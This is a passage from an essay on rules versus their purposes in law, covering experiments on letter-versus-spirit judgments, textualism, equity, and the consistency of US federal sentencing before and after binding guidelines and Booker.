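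In the next experiment, the rules all had good purposes, and the researchers varied facts irrelevant to the rule. A blind person takes a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant in a city that bans dogs from restaurants. In one version the owner is caring, and in the other the owner has put the dog in an uncomfortable carrier just after an operation. In cases like this, where someone broke a rule's wording but not its purpose, the average rating was 2.6 for decent people and 4.4 for blameworthy ones. The cruel owner may deserve punishment for cruelty, but both owners did the same thing as far as the dog ban is concerned.

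The participants might have been using the only question available to condemn the owner. So the researchers repeated the experiment with separate questions about whether the act was wrong and whether it broke the rule. The difference shrank but remained, at 4.1 against 4.7. This suggests that people's view of the person also affects what they think the rule forbids.

An earlier study, *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014), found a related effect in several legal settings: people may hold someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law even if that person has kept to the letter.

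### Four seconds or fifteen

Flanagan and colleagues also tested whether people become more literal when they have time to think. Of 359 participants, some had to answer within four seconds. The others had to wait at least fifteen seconds and could reread the story while they briefly explained their answer in writing. The table shows how many said that the person had broken the rule.

| What the person did | Within 4 seconds | After 15 seconds |
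|---|---|---|
| Broke the words and defeated the purpose | 94% | 96% |
| Broke only the words | 52% | 67% |
| Defeated only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
| Neither | 7% | 6% |

People given more time judged the easy cases no differently, but they followed the wording of the rule more closely in both kinds of hard case. The researchers suggest that police officers, who often have to decide quickly, may rely more on their moral reactions when applying a rule than the court that later reviews their decision. That may be right, but the slower group also had to write down a reason, which might be what made them follow the wording more closely. If so, a busy official who had to give reasons would also become more literal.

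Even with time to reflect, people do not always put a rule's wording above its purpose. In another experiment, 404 people judged cases without time pressure. In one case, a headmaster bans phones from the classroom and a pupil texts friends from a new Apple watch. When the purpose of a rule was easy to guess, such as getting pupils to pay attention, people thought that defeating it was a slightly clearer violation than breaking only the wording (2.8 against 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4). When the purpose was obscure, such as reducing envy of other pupils' gadgets, they thought that breaking only the wording was the clearer violation (3.3 against 2.6). It made no difference whether the person in the story knew the purpose.

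This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, because we can expect people to respect a rule's purpose only if they could have worked it out. It also explains why the guide dog is such a hard case, since the rule's wording and purpose are both obvious and they conflict.

All these results come from short stories in which nothing was at stake for the participants. Real officials also have to find out what happened, and people may appeal their decisions.

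### Why lawyers read more literally

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022) extended the research to 15 countries, with 5,794 participants across all its studies. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the scenarios used. To prevent accidents, a law punishes any driver whose breath test shows a trace of alcohol. One driver fails the test after using mouthwash, and another passes it after taking ecstasy.

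People generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, but how much more varied markedly between countries, because moral views of the act had more influence in some places than in others. Lawyers were more literal than laypeople, and according to Leiden University (2022), this held even when the literal answer conflicted with the lawyers' own moral view of the act.

Lawyers may have learned at law school to keep to a rule's literal meaning, but the need to coordinate with others could also explain the habit. In a game that tested this explanation, two players judged cases without communicating and had an incentive to give the same answer. The incentive made them keep more closely to the literal meaning.

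Suppose half of all judges think the driver who used mouthwash deserves punishment and half do not. If every judge follows their own view, two judges picked at random will agree only half the time. If they all follow the words of the statute, they will always agree. They would also always agree if they all let the driver off, but no judge can count on the others to do that, whereas they have all read the same statute. *Legal Interpretation as Coordination* (2025) argues that judges are often in this position, because they want their readings to match those of other judges, officials and the public. The plain meaning gives them a common reading to choose.

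This is probably the best argument for textualism as a way to treat like cases alike. It doesn't address whether the driver deserves the punishment, and it holds only to the extent that people read the words the same way. *Traditional and Computational Canons* measured this with 180 disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning by applying one canon of interpretation over another. The participants were 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people. In a given case, about three-quarters of them tended to choose the same reading, and the court had chosen that reading in four out of five cases.

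This is more agreement than Llewellyn's pairs of opposing canons would suggest, but it is still far from uniform. If exactly three-quarters of readers favour one interpretation, two readers picked at random will agree about five times in eight. However, people had taken these disputes to court, so agreement about ordinary cases is presumably much higher.

### Water for hikers, water for smugglers

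Textualists also hope that attention to the words will keep a judge's sympathies out of the decision. The Israeli law professor Ori Katz tested this with four stories in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*. In one, participants decide whether leaving plastic containers of drinking water outdoors is "littering". Some read that the water was for hikers and others that it was for drug smugglers. In another, an airline owes compensation if the "commencement of flight" is at least eight hours late. The aircraft left the terminal 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. The passenger either rarely complains and suffered badly from the delay, or is always looking for compensation and hardly suffered.

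Katz told some participants to focus on the plain meaning of the law, others on what the legislature would have intended, and others on the best policy. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more support the sympathetic person received than the unsympathetic one. The figures for practitioners cover only the flight and water stories, because practitioners showed no significant bias in the other two.

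| Instruction | 262 American laypeople | 329 Israeli legal practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the plain meaning | −1.5 | 8.6 |
| Follow the legislature's intention | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| Follow the best policy | 26.4 | 27.9 |

When Katz asked the practitioners for their reasons, very few mentioned the facts that made a person sympathetic. Only 17 of the 329 did so in the water case and 14 in the flight case, and the table leaves those answers out. The others either did not notice that these facts influenced them or did not think they could give them as a reason. This weakens one possible defense of the larger gaps, that a sensible legislature might want to compensate the passenger who suffered and not the one who was just trying to get money.

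Telling participants to follow the words made them less partial, but their decisions were no more predictable, and so no more consistent with one another. Katz had expected that if the instruction worked, it might be because the words gave clearer answers, but participants did not find the plain meaning clearer than the legislature's intention or the best policy. Katz thinks the instruction may help simply by giving people fewer things to consider. It might have helped less if participants had seen real evidence of what the legislature wanted, instead of having to guess.

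Katz assigned each person a method at random, but real judges can often choose their own. Katz cites a study by Frank Cross of 120 Supreme Court decisions, in which both conservative and liberal justices generally used plain meaning to support results that matched their ideology. A method can't do much to restrain judges who choose it when it supports the result they want.

Textualists also disagree with one another. In *Textualism's Defining Moment*, Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia (2023) list choices that regularly divide textualists and that textualist theory does not settle, and argue that textualism as the Supreme Court now practises it undermines the rule of law. Pojanowski (2026), in *Faces of Formalism*, traces the complaint to a confusion between two aims, loyalty to the original sources of law and constraint through predictable methods. A judge who studies an old statute faithfully may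 still reach an answer that nobody could have predicted.

### The case for equity

Purposivists still claim to be interpreting the rule, while a judge who uses equity admits that the rule covers the case and corrects the result anyway. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle imagines a law that sets a severe penalty for striking someone with a metal object, and a man who hits another with his hand while wearing a ring. The written law makes him guilty of the more serious offence, although nobody would think he had committed it.

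Aristotle blamed unfair results on the generality of law, not on the legislator, so he thought the judge should decide as the legislator would have if he had been present and known the facts. He compared this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

Legal systems have given the job of correcting such results to very different people.

In medieval England, people who could get no justice from the ordinary courts petitioned the king, who passed their petitions to his chancellor. The chancellor's court, *Chancery*, became known for helping mortgage borrowers. Under the common law, a borrower who repaid a day late could permanently lose his land, even if it was worth far more than the debt. Chancery let him recover it by paying the debt with interest. The letter of the contract favoured the lender, but late payment did him little harm compared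 with the borrower's loss of the land.

A *pardon* leaves the rule alone and removes some or all of the punishment. In 1884 two English sailors, Dudley and Stephens, were tried for murder. Their yacht had sunk, and they had killed and eaten the cabin boy while starving in an open boat. The court refused to accept necessity as an excuse for murder and sentenced them to death. The Crown then reduced the sentence to six months in prison. The court could announce a strict rule partly because the Crown could reduce the punishment.

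Juries can do something similar by acquitting a defendant who has clearly broken the law, which Americans call *jury nullification*. English law once prescribed death for stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the defendant. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape. A century later, all-white juries in the South acquitted white men who had murdered Black people. All these juries followed their sense of justice, so the power to acquit against the law allows racist acquittals as well as merciful ones.

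If moral judgment affects what people think a rule forbids, a juror who acquits against the letter of the rule may sincerely believe that the defendant did not break it. Flanagan and colleagues therefore think it may be misleading to describe nullification, as researchers usually do, as a choice between following the law and following one's conscience. Such a juror is more honest than that description suggests, but a jury with different moral views may still convict the next defendant.

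### The gap

One of the main reasons to follow a rule even when it seems unfair is distrust of the person who would decide on exceptions. *Textualism as an Equality Practice?* traces one version of this idea to the legal scholar John Manning and the Supreme Court justice Neil Gorsuch. They argue that judges may make exceptions for the powerful, whereas everyone can claim the benefit of the written terms. Another reason is that people rely on rules. A lender who cannot be sure of getting the land when a borrower pays late may charge all borrowers more, including those who pay on time.

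These are good reasons for a lawmaker to issue a rule and want everyone to follow it, but they don't obviously give a person good reason to follow it when they can see that doing so would cause harm. The law professor Larry Alexander calls this difference "the gap", and Schauer calls it the asymmetry of authority.

Suppose a hospital forbids nurses to give a particular painkiller without a doctor's signature. In a year, there are 100 occasions when no doctor is available and a nurse feels certain that the patient should have the drug. The nurses are right 70 times and wrong 30 times. Breaking the rule saves the patient a day of pain when the nurse is right, but makes the patient ill for four days when the nurse is wrong.

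If the nurses always break the rule, they prevent 70 days of pain and cause 120 days of illness. The hospital should therefore want them to obey on all 100 occasions, including the 70 when obeying only does harm. But a nurse who knows that a case is one of those 70 has no reason to leave the patient in pain just because other nurses make mistakes.

The nurse can narrow the gap by remembering that the 30 who were wrong felt just as certain. If all she knows is that she belongs to a group that is right 70% of the time, she should expect breaking the rule to prevent 0.7 days of pain and cause 1.2 days of illness on average, so even by her own standards she should obey it. Breaking the rule would do more good than harm only if she were right more than 80% of the time.

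This does not help with a nurse who really has better evidence than the others, perhaps because she watched the doctor sign the form before somebody lost it. The hospital might like to excuse nurses who truly know better, but if it announces that exception, the 30 who only think they know better will use it too. So it may have to discipline a nurse for doing what it agrees was best for the patient. Alexander thinks nothing can close the gap completely. It can arise even among unselfish people. He and Emily Sherwin argue that people who always wanted to do the right thing would still need firm rules, because they would disagree about what the right thing was.

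Schauer suggests a compromise in which officials follow the rule unless the reasons against it are especially strong. A nurse would follow the rule despite a small doubt but break it to save a life. Many conscientious officials probably work like this already. The compromise reduces the worst harms, but the nurse still has to judge whether her reasons are strong enough, and she may misjudge that just as she misjudged the drug.

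### Should we trust evolved intuitions?

The case for equity assumes that when a result seems unfair, that is some evidence that it is. Several writers have denied this, arguing that the feeling comes from evolution or a crude mental shortcut.

The psychologist Joshua Greene studied cases in which one death would save five people. Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, but they would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in parts of the brain associated with emotion. He argued that we evolved an aversion to harming people at close quarters, and that it responds to morally irrelevant details, such as whether we use our hands. He took a similar view of the wish to see wrongdoers suffer, arguing that it may have evolved because punishment discouraged cheats, so we should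 not treat it as an insight into what wrongdoers deserve.

Sunstein thinks many moral intuitions, including outrage, are heuristics that sometimes misfire. In one experiment he discusses, people chose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first, which was almost twice as dangerous. They seem to have applied a rule against betrayal, which is sensible when judging people, even though an air bag can't betray anyone.

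The philosopher Sharon Street made a more general argument in 2006. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and selection did not push us towards them, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values matched them. If selection did push us towards them, we need to know how, and it is simpler to say that our ancestors valued certain things because doing so helped them to have children.

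Street concluded that moral truths depend on our attitudes. On that view, a judgment of fairness can be sound if a person still holds it after comparing it with the other things they value. Her argument is often misread as a reason to ignore intuitions of fairness.

Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, replied to Greene in 2009 that the brain scans added nothing to his argument. Greene's argument needs the premise that it makes no moral difference whether we kill with our hands or with a switch. Brain scans can't establish this premise, so we have to decide whether it is true by thinking about cases, which means relying on the kind of intuition that Greene wanted to discredit.

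The philosopher Guy Kahane showed in 2011 that arguments from evolution are hard to limit to the beliefs they target. These arguments conclude that a belief is unjustified because evolution explains it and evolution does not track moral truth. But evolution also explains why we think that pain is bad and that we should care about other people's welfare. If the argument discredits the wish to punish wrongdoers, it also discredits the utilitarian's concern for suffering, which leaves the law no other view to use instead.

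These replies apply to the experiments on rules, where quick answers followed moral feeling and slow answers followed the text. That order doesn't show that reason recommends following the text. Someone would still have to argue that the driver who used mouthwash ought to be punished.

Narrower challenges to intuition are stronger. The objection that a guide dog's recent operation is irrelevant to whether the dog may enter a restaurant doesn't depend on a theory of evolution. Katz's practitioners favoured the hikers over the smugglers, but almost none of them was willing to offer that as a reason. People who fail by their own standards in this way have reason to distrust their judgment in that kind of case, but they don't have to distrust every feeling of unfairness.

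### Does unfair law lose obedience?

Even someone who distrusts intuitions might want the law to follow them for practical reasons. Paul Robinson, who studied how people rank crimes, developed this argument with the psychologist John Darley in the 1990s. The police cannot watch everybody, so the law depends on people who obey because they think they should, or because their friends would disapprove if they didn't. The law can influence them in unfamiliar matters, such as insider trading, only if they have generally found it right in familiar ones. Each time it punishes someone they think is innocent, or lets off someone they think is guilty, it loses some of this *moral credibility*. People then become more willing to break other laws, and witnesses and jurors less willing to help.

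Experiments offer some support for both parts of the argument. PsyPost's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* reports four experiments in which people judged the same act to be more wrong if it was illegal, even when the offender had broken the law unintentionally. So the law seems to have some moral influence, and it may lose some of it when people think laws are unjust. The legal scholar Janice Nadler found in 2005 that people who had read about laws they thought unjust said they were more willing to break unrelated ones, such as traffic laws.

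What people say they would do is weak evidence, though, and brief annoyance after reading a news story may not change how anyone drives. Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein concluded from their own surveys in 2013 that matching punishments to popular opinion would probably increase obedience only slightly. Robinson and Darley's own research with Kevin Carlsmith raises another difficulty. They asked residents of American states with different criminal laws what their state's law was. Many did not know and tended to guess that it matched their own opinion, and people who assume this will not notice most of the ways the law differs from what they think it should be.

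Critics also object that the intuitions may be bad. Many Americans once thought that a husband could not rape his wife, and waiting for them to change their minds before changing the law would have failed the victims. Robinson and Darley accepted that the law may sometimes need to lead public opinion, but thought it should do so selectively. The PsyPost experiments suggest that the law can lead opinion, since making something illegal may itself persuade people that it is wrong.

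The argument doesn't clearly favour equity over rules. People may lose respect for the law if they hear that a court has punished the driver who used mouthwash, but also if they hear that it let that driver off after punishing another for the same thing. In most of the experiments, people tended to favour the letter of the rule, so a literal decision may offend fewer of them than its critics expect.

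### What becomes of an exception

Suppose the restaurant that bans dogs admits the blind customer's guide dog. The next day, a customer arrives with a dog that can warn her of epileptic seizures, and the day after that another brings a dog that keeps him calm in crowds. The owner has to decide whether the first exception covers these dogs too.

The owner could state a reason and stick to it, for example by admitting any dog trained to assist a disabled person. But this is a new rule, and it will admit a trained dog that barks all evening and exclude an untrained one that sleeps under the table. It may still be much better than the old rule, because it gets fewer cases wrong. But if the owner makes an exception for each hard case it produces, the rule will eventually become too complicated for the waiters to remember.

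The owner could instead tell the waiters to use their judgment and treat no decision as a precedent. The waiters could then bend the rule to fit each customer, like Aristotle's builders with their lead ruler. But a kind waiter will admit the nervous customer's dog on Monday and a strict one will refuse it on Tuesday. Waiters may also be more generous to customers they like, as the experiments suggest.

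Chancery at first decided cases by the chancellor's conscience. In the seventeenth century, the lawyer John Selden complained that this made equity vary from one chancellor to the next, as if the standard measure of length were the chancellor's own foot. Later chancellors responded by following precedent. In 1818 Lord Eldon said that nothing would pain him more than to have deserved Selden's reproach, and that the principles of equity should be almost as fixed as those of the common law. Borrowers could now predict how Chancery would treat a late payment, but its rules had become rigid, like those it had originally corrected.

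Something similar happened in Ireland. If officials treat six weeks abroad as the limit, an applicant who was away for 43 days has much the same complaint as someone the High Court would have refused over a day trip. In 2023 the Irish parliament changed the law to allow 70 days abroad, and to let the minister allow another 30 in exceptional circumstances. Some deserving people will still exceed the new limit by a day, and officials may disagree about which circumstances are exceptional.

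## Do binding guidelines make human judges more consistent?

Lawmakers can require officials to choose from a narrow range of outcomes instead of letting them decide which circumstances are exceptional. The largest test of this comes from the American federal courts. Before November 1987, federal judges could usually choose any sentence up to the maximum Congress had set for the crime, and appeal courts rarely interfered. Congress then introduced binding guidelines, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made them optional. Researchers can therefore compare judges' behaviour before, during and after the binding period.

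### Fifty judges, the same files

Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, wrote in 1973 that the sentencing powers of judges like himself were "terrifying and intolerable". He then helped organise an experiment to find out how much judges differed. Fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont received the same files by post, five a week for six weeks, and wrote down a sentence for each defendant (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974, *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*). The organisers picked the first twenty cases to represent the courts' ordinary work. These are the results for four of those cases.

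| Crime | Most severe sentence | Median | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years and a $65,000 fine | 10 years and a $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years and a $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Income tax offence | 3 years and a $5,000 fine | 1 year and a $5,000 fine | 3 months and a $5,000 fine |

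These gaps reflect broad disagreement among the judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In the extortion case, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. More experienced judges agreed with each other no more than newer ones did.

The judges disagreed mainly about which defendants deserved severity. Differences in how harsh they were overall explained surprisingly little of the disagreement. Of the 50 judges, 29 were close to the middle in average severity, but 26 of them were among the ten most severe judges in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in at least one other.

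The Department of Justice sponsored a similar exercise in 1981, in which 208 federal judges sentenced 16 invented defendants. Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein reanalysed it in their book *Noise* (2021). They use *noise* to mean unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, and they split it into two parts. *Level noise* is how much judges differ in their average severity. *Pattern noise* is how much they still differ about particular cases once we allow for those averages. If we measure each by its standard deviation, the parts combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

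> total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In the 1981 exercise, the average sentence was about 7 years. Level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years, which makes total noise about 3.4 years.

Exercises like these may exaggerate disagreement between judges, because the judges never met the defendants and knew that nobody would go to prison. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) also cites a later analysis which found that much of the apparent disagreement in the New York study came from different assumptions about how long the defendant would actually serve. A judge who writes "12 years" and expects parole after four may not disagree with a judge who writes "4 years" and expects the prisoner to serve them all.

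### Learning from the luck of the draw

Court records show how judges sentence real defendants, but each judge hears different cases. A judge whose sentences average eight years may simply have had more violent defendants. Many courts assign cases by lot to stop lawyers from picking their judge, which also solves this problem. Some clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards, which they shuffled in the dark or sealed with wax to prevent tampering. If every judge gets a large random share of the cases, the caseloads should be about equally serious, and any large difference in average sentences must come from the judges.

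The method has two weaknesses. Even identical judges would have slightly different averages by chance, so researchers must estimate how much of the gap is luck. The method also misses most pattern noise. Suppose one judge gives every robber ten years and every fraudster two, while another does the opposite. If they hear equal numbers of robbers and fraudsters, both will average six years and look consistent. Estimates from random assignment therefore probably understate how much a defendant's sentence depends on the judge.

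Even so, they can be startling. *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) examined decisions on asylum claims by people who said they would face persecution at home. According to Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*, immigration judges granted asylum in 54% of cases in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta. Part of that gap may be because the applicants came from different countries. But in a single Miami courthouse, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%.

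An applicant's chances also depended on whether they had a lawyer, and on the judge's gender and previous work. Applicants with lawyers may do better partly because lawyers choose clients with strong cases. That choice can't explain the effect of the judge's gender if clerks assign judges at random. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a later report from a research group at Syracuse University, found that differences between judges had grown. It suggested pressure to decide cases faster as a possible cause, but had no definite proof.

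### Parole before and after lunch

A judge might also decide the same case differently at different times of day, which would be a failure of repeatability. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. According to Good Authority's *Jerome Frank vindicated*, they collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges had made over 50 days. A late-morning snack and a lunch break divided each judge's day into three sessions. About 65% of rulings favoured the prisoner at the start of a session, but almost none did by the end. The figure returned to about 65% after the break.

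Few sessions lasted long enough to reach the lowest points on that curve. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that the figures for late cases come from small samples, and that the rate did not quite reach zero on most days.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break and were less likely to get parole at any time of day. Andreas Glöckner pointed out that a similar pattern could arise if judges planned their breaks sensibly. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and refusals about five. If six minutes remain before lunch and a judge can tell from the file roughly how long a case will take, the judge will fit in a likely refusal and leave a likely approval until afterwards. The last cases before lunch will then be mostly refusals, even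 if hunger never changes a decision.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, tested both explanations on newly collected data from the same setting. They found a similar but weaker pattern that did not seem to depend on lawyers, and little sign that planned session lengths were the main cause. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

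There is still some evidence that prisoners do a little worse later in a session. The drop originally reported is probably much too large to be caused by hunger or tiredness, and nobody has established which, if either, is responsible. The study is weak support for the old joke that justice depends on what the judge ate for breakfast. The evidence for differences between judges is much stronger.

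### How the grid produces a sentence

Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984. Its main sponsors were Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican. Liberals wanted judges to treat defendants equally, and conservatives also thought that many judges were too soft. The act created the United States Sentencing Commission to write guidelines. The commission started from the average sentences that judges had given, instead of ranking every crime from scratch. Stephen Breyer thought people would never agree on such a ranking.

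The guidelines centre on a grid with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and 6 columns for the defendant's criminal record. Each of the 258 boxes contains a range of months, and the top of the range is generally no more than 25% above the bottom. Suppose a man shows a gun to a bank clerk, takes $5,000 and later pleads guilty. Under the 2024 edition, the judge would find the row as follows:

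- Robbery starts at level 20.
- The money belonged to a bank, which adds 2 levels.
- The robber brandished a gun, which adds 5.
- He accepted responsibility and pleaded guilty early, which takes off 3.

That makes level 24. If he has no criminal record, he belongs in the first column, where the range is 51 to 63 months. If he has already served two prison sentences of more than 13 months each, he normally belongs in the third column, where the range is 63 to 78 months.

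While the guidelines were binding, a judge could go outside the range in only two situations. The prosecutor could ask for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped prosecute someone else, or the judge could explain why the case was unusual in a way the commission had not adequately considered.

### Before, during and after

Anderson and colleagues used random assignment to compare judges before and after the guidelines took effect. They analysed 77,201 cases from 26 court offices and counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero. In 1986 and 1987, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. Between 1988 and 1993, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap in months shrank proportionally less than the percentage gap because sentences grew longer.

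The guidelines probably account for some of the increase in consistency, but perhaps not all of it. They did not apply to crimes committed before November 1987, so about half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 fell outside them. Congress had also introduced long minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, which left judges less room to differ. Before the 1984 act abolished parole, parole officials, who had their own grid, decided when prisoners were released, and they may already have evened out many of the differences between judges. The consistency of time served may therefore have improved less than these figures suggest, if it improved at all.

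The binding system ended with *United States v. Booker* in 2005. Judges had been raising sentences because of facts that no jury had found, such as the quantity of drugs involved. The Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, and remedied it by making the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the range but no longer had to follow it. In 2007 the Court told appeal courts to defer more to sentencing judges (*Gall*) and allowed judges to sentence outside the range because they disagreed with the commission's policy (*Kimbrough*).

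In *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, the economist and lawyer Crystal Yang (2013) measured how differences between judges changed after *Booker*. In the draft of the study, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average, which means harsher than about five in six judges, added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions. In the version published in 2014, which covered almost 400,000 defendants, she also concluded that disparities had doubled. Judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the binding system, so some of the longer-serving judges may have been following them out of habit.

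Yang used a different measure from Anderson's team. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, multiplying Yang's figures by about 1.13 gives the expected gap between two randomly chosen judges.

| Period | Expected gap between two judges |
|---|---|
| 1986–87, before the guidelines | 4.9 months |
| 1988–93, binding guidelines | 3.9 months |
| 2000 to *Booker*, binding guidelines | about 2.9 months |
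| After the 2007 decisions, advisory guidelines | about 6.0 months |

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different courts and methods. But it suggests that judges became more consistent with one another under binding guidelines, and less so when the guidelines became advisory.

More recent reports have similar findings. Law360 describes a Sentencing Commission study that compared judges within the same city. In most cities, sentences increasingly depended on which judge got the case, although in Oklahoma City the differences between judges shrank. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared the median sentences of judges in the same courthouse. The gap was 16 months or more in half of the courthouses, and there was no gap in 7 of the 159. These gaps look much larger than Yang's partly because they don't measure the difference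 between two typical judges. Differences in caseloads may also account for some of them.

The commission's annual statistics also show judges sentencing outside the ranges more often. Shortly before *Booker*, about 70% of sentences fell inside the range, but by the early 2020s fewer than half did. Prosecutors had requested many of the sentences below the range, so the decline does not purely reflect judges' independence.

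*Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History* criticises Congress and the commission for never properly adapting the system to the decision. The commission partly adapted it in November 2025. Until then, judges were supposed to calculate the range, consider a long list of official reasons for departing from it, and then weigh the general purposes of sentencing. The commission deleted most of the list and kept the first and last steps. This simplified the manual, but the commission did not intend it to change sentences, and the guidelines remain advisory.

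### Prosecutors

Limiting judges' choices gives more influence to whoever makes the earlier decisions, such as the prosecutor who chooses the charges. The bank robber's prosecutor could add a charge for brandishing a gun during a violent crime, which carries a mandatory minimum of seven years, served after the robbery sentence. To avoid counting the gun twice, the guidelines drop the 5 levels for it, and the range for the robbery falls to 30 to 37 months. The additional 84 months bring the total to 114 to 121 months, about twice what he would otherwise have faced. Even under the advisory guidelines, the judge can shorten only the robbery sentence.

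Two men who committed the same robbery might therefore get very different sentences from the same judge because they had different prosecutors. A study that compares only judges would not count this as disparity. Yang found that prosecutors did not seem to charge mandatory minimums uniformly, and that their choices appeared to depend partly on the judge.

Prosecutors also differ in how they reward cooperation. According to Anderson and colleagues, defendants in 1994 got a lower sentence for helping the prosecution in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. Police can affect the sentence too, because an undercover officer who asks to buy more drugs can push the seller into a higher row of the grid. Nobody has measured all these differences together, so we don't know whether the binding guidelines made the whole system more consistent or mostly moved the inconsistency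 to an earlier stage.

Giving discretion back to judges does not seem to have increased racial disparity. The American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013) presents research that followed cases from arrest to sentence, including decisions about charges and plea bargains. Unlike the Sentencing Commission, the researchers found no evidence that *Booker* had made racial disparity worse. The Washington State Sentencing Guidelines Commission quotes another study in which racial disparities were generally lower when judges had more discretion. Judges can disagree more with each other without becoming more biased against one group, since some may depart from the guidelines to correct a bias in the guidelines themselves.

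### When consistency is the problem

Anderson and colleagues distinguish *disparity*, which comes from who decides the case, from *disproportionality*, which is variation not justified by any relevant difference between the cases. If every judge gave every convicted person five years, the judges would agree perfectly, but the sentences would be absurd. Guidelines can reduce disparity and increase disproportionality. Critics complained, for example, that judges could no longer give a shorter sentence to a fraudster who had already lost their career and reputation, although others might think it fair to ignore such losses.

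Cocaine sentences are a clearer example. From 1986, federal law prescribed the same minimum sentence for 5 grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the guidelines used the same ratio. Most people convicted of crack offences were Black. Judges who followed the rule treated crack defendants alike, but many judges thought the two drugs were too similar to justify the gap. *Kimbrough* allowed judges to act on that view. Only some did, so sentences became less consistent, but they were probably fairer for the defendants who benefited. In 2010 Congress cut the ratio to 18 to 1.

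In 2012, Kate Stith, who had helped to measure the earlier fall in disparity, and Amy Baron-Evans defended the advisory system, partly because they thought judges' discretion had improved racial fairness. In the commission's 2010 survey, which Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges thought the advisory guidelines served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3% preferred the binding ones. But judges have an obvious interest in the answer, and defendants might disagree.

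### Is disagreement a kind of error?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that institutions worry too much about bias and too little about noise. Suppose two people each deserve five years, and one gets three years while the other gets seven. The average is right, so there is no bias, but both sentences are wrong. Statisticians often score errors by squaring them, so that large mistakes count for more, and on this measure bias and noise matter equally:

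> average squared error = bias² + noise²

Besides guidelines, the three recommend having several people judge a case independently and averaging their answers. Averaging three judges' answers divides the noise by the square root of three, which would reduce the 3.4 years in the 1981 exercise to about 2. It would also take three times as much of the judges' time and would not correct a bias that all three judges shared.

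Talking to colleagues may be less effective. In the New York study, ten of the judges came from a district where each judge normally consulted two others before sentencing. When these judges sentenced the files alone, they still disagreed widely. Consultation may have influenced their decisions in actual cases, but they had not learned a common approach from it.

A critic can object that the formula for average squared error assumes there is a correct sentence. Frankel himself described some judges who gave the maximum sentence to men who refused to fight in a war, and others who gave almost no prison time to those acting on principle. The two groups may have understood the facts equally well but disagreed about what punishment is for. Partridge and Eldridge thought each judge in their study might be able to explain all of his sentences rationally and consistently, though there would have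 to be many different explanations among the judges.

Some people who study asylum decisions also doubt that strict uniformity is worth its drawbacks. Schoenholtz and colleagues decided against quotas for how often officials grant asylum, and instead recommended better training and stronger, more independent appeals. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the law professor Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic responses and thought we sometimes have to learn to live with inconsistency.

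Disagreement between judges doesn't prove that any particular judge made a mistake, as the objection says. But that does little to justify a system in which a defendant gets three years or twenty depending on which judge a clerk assigns by drawing cards. A defendant who gets the severe judge has no reason to accept that judge's theory of punishment over another judge's. If reasonable people disagree about whether prison should deter, reform or give people what they deserve, a legislature can choose between these aims in public, and the same choice can then apply to everyone.

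The objection is stronger when the differences are small or the rule may be bad. Forcing every judge to choose a sentence between 51 and 63 months may not be worth much if it stops them from noticing what is unusual about a defendant. If all judges had applied the crack ratio without comment, the commission would have had less evidence that something was wrong with it. Under advisory guidelines, judges can provide such evidence by explaining why they left the range, but they can also leave it for reasons that few other judges share.

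## Can fairness be defined by a formula?

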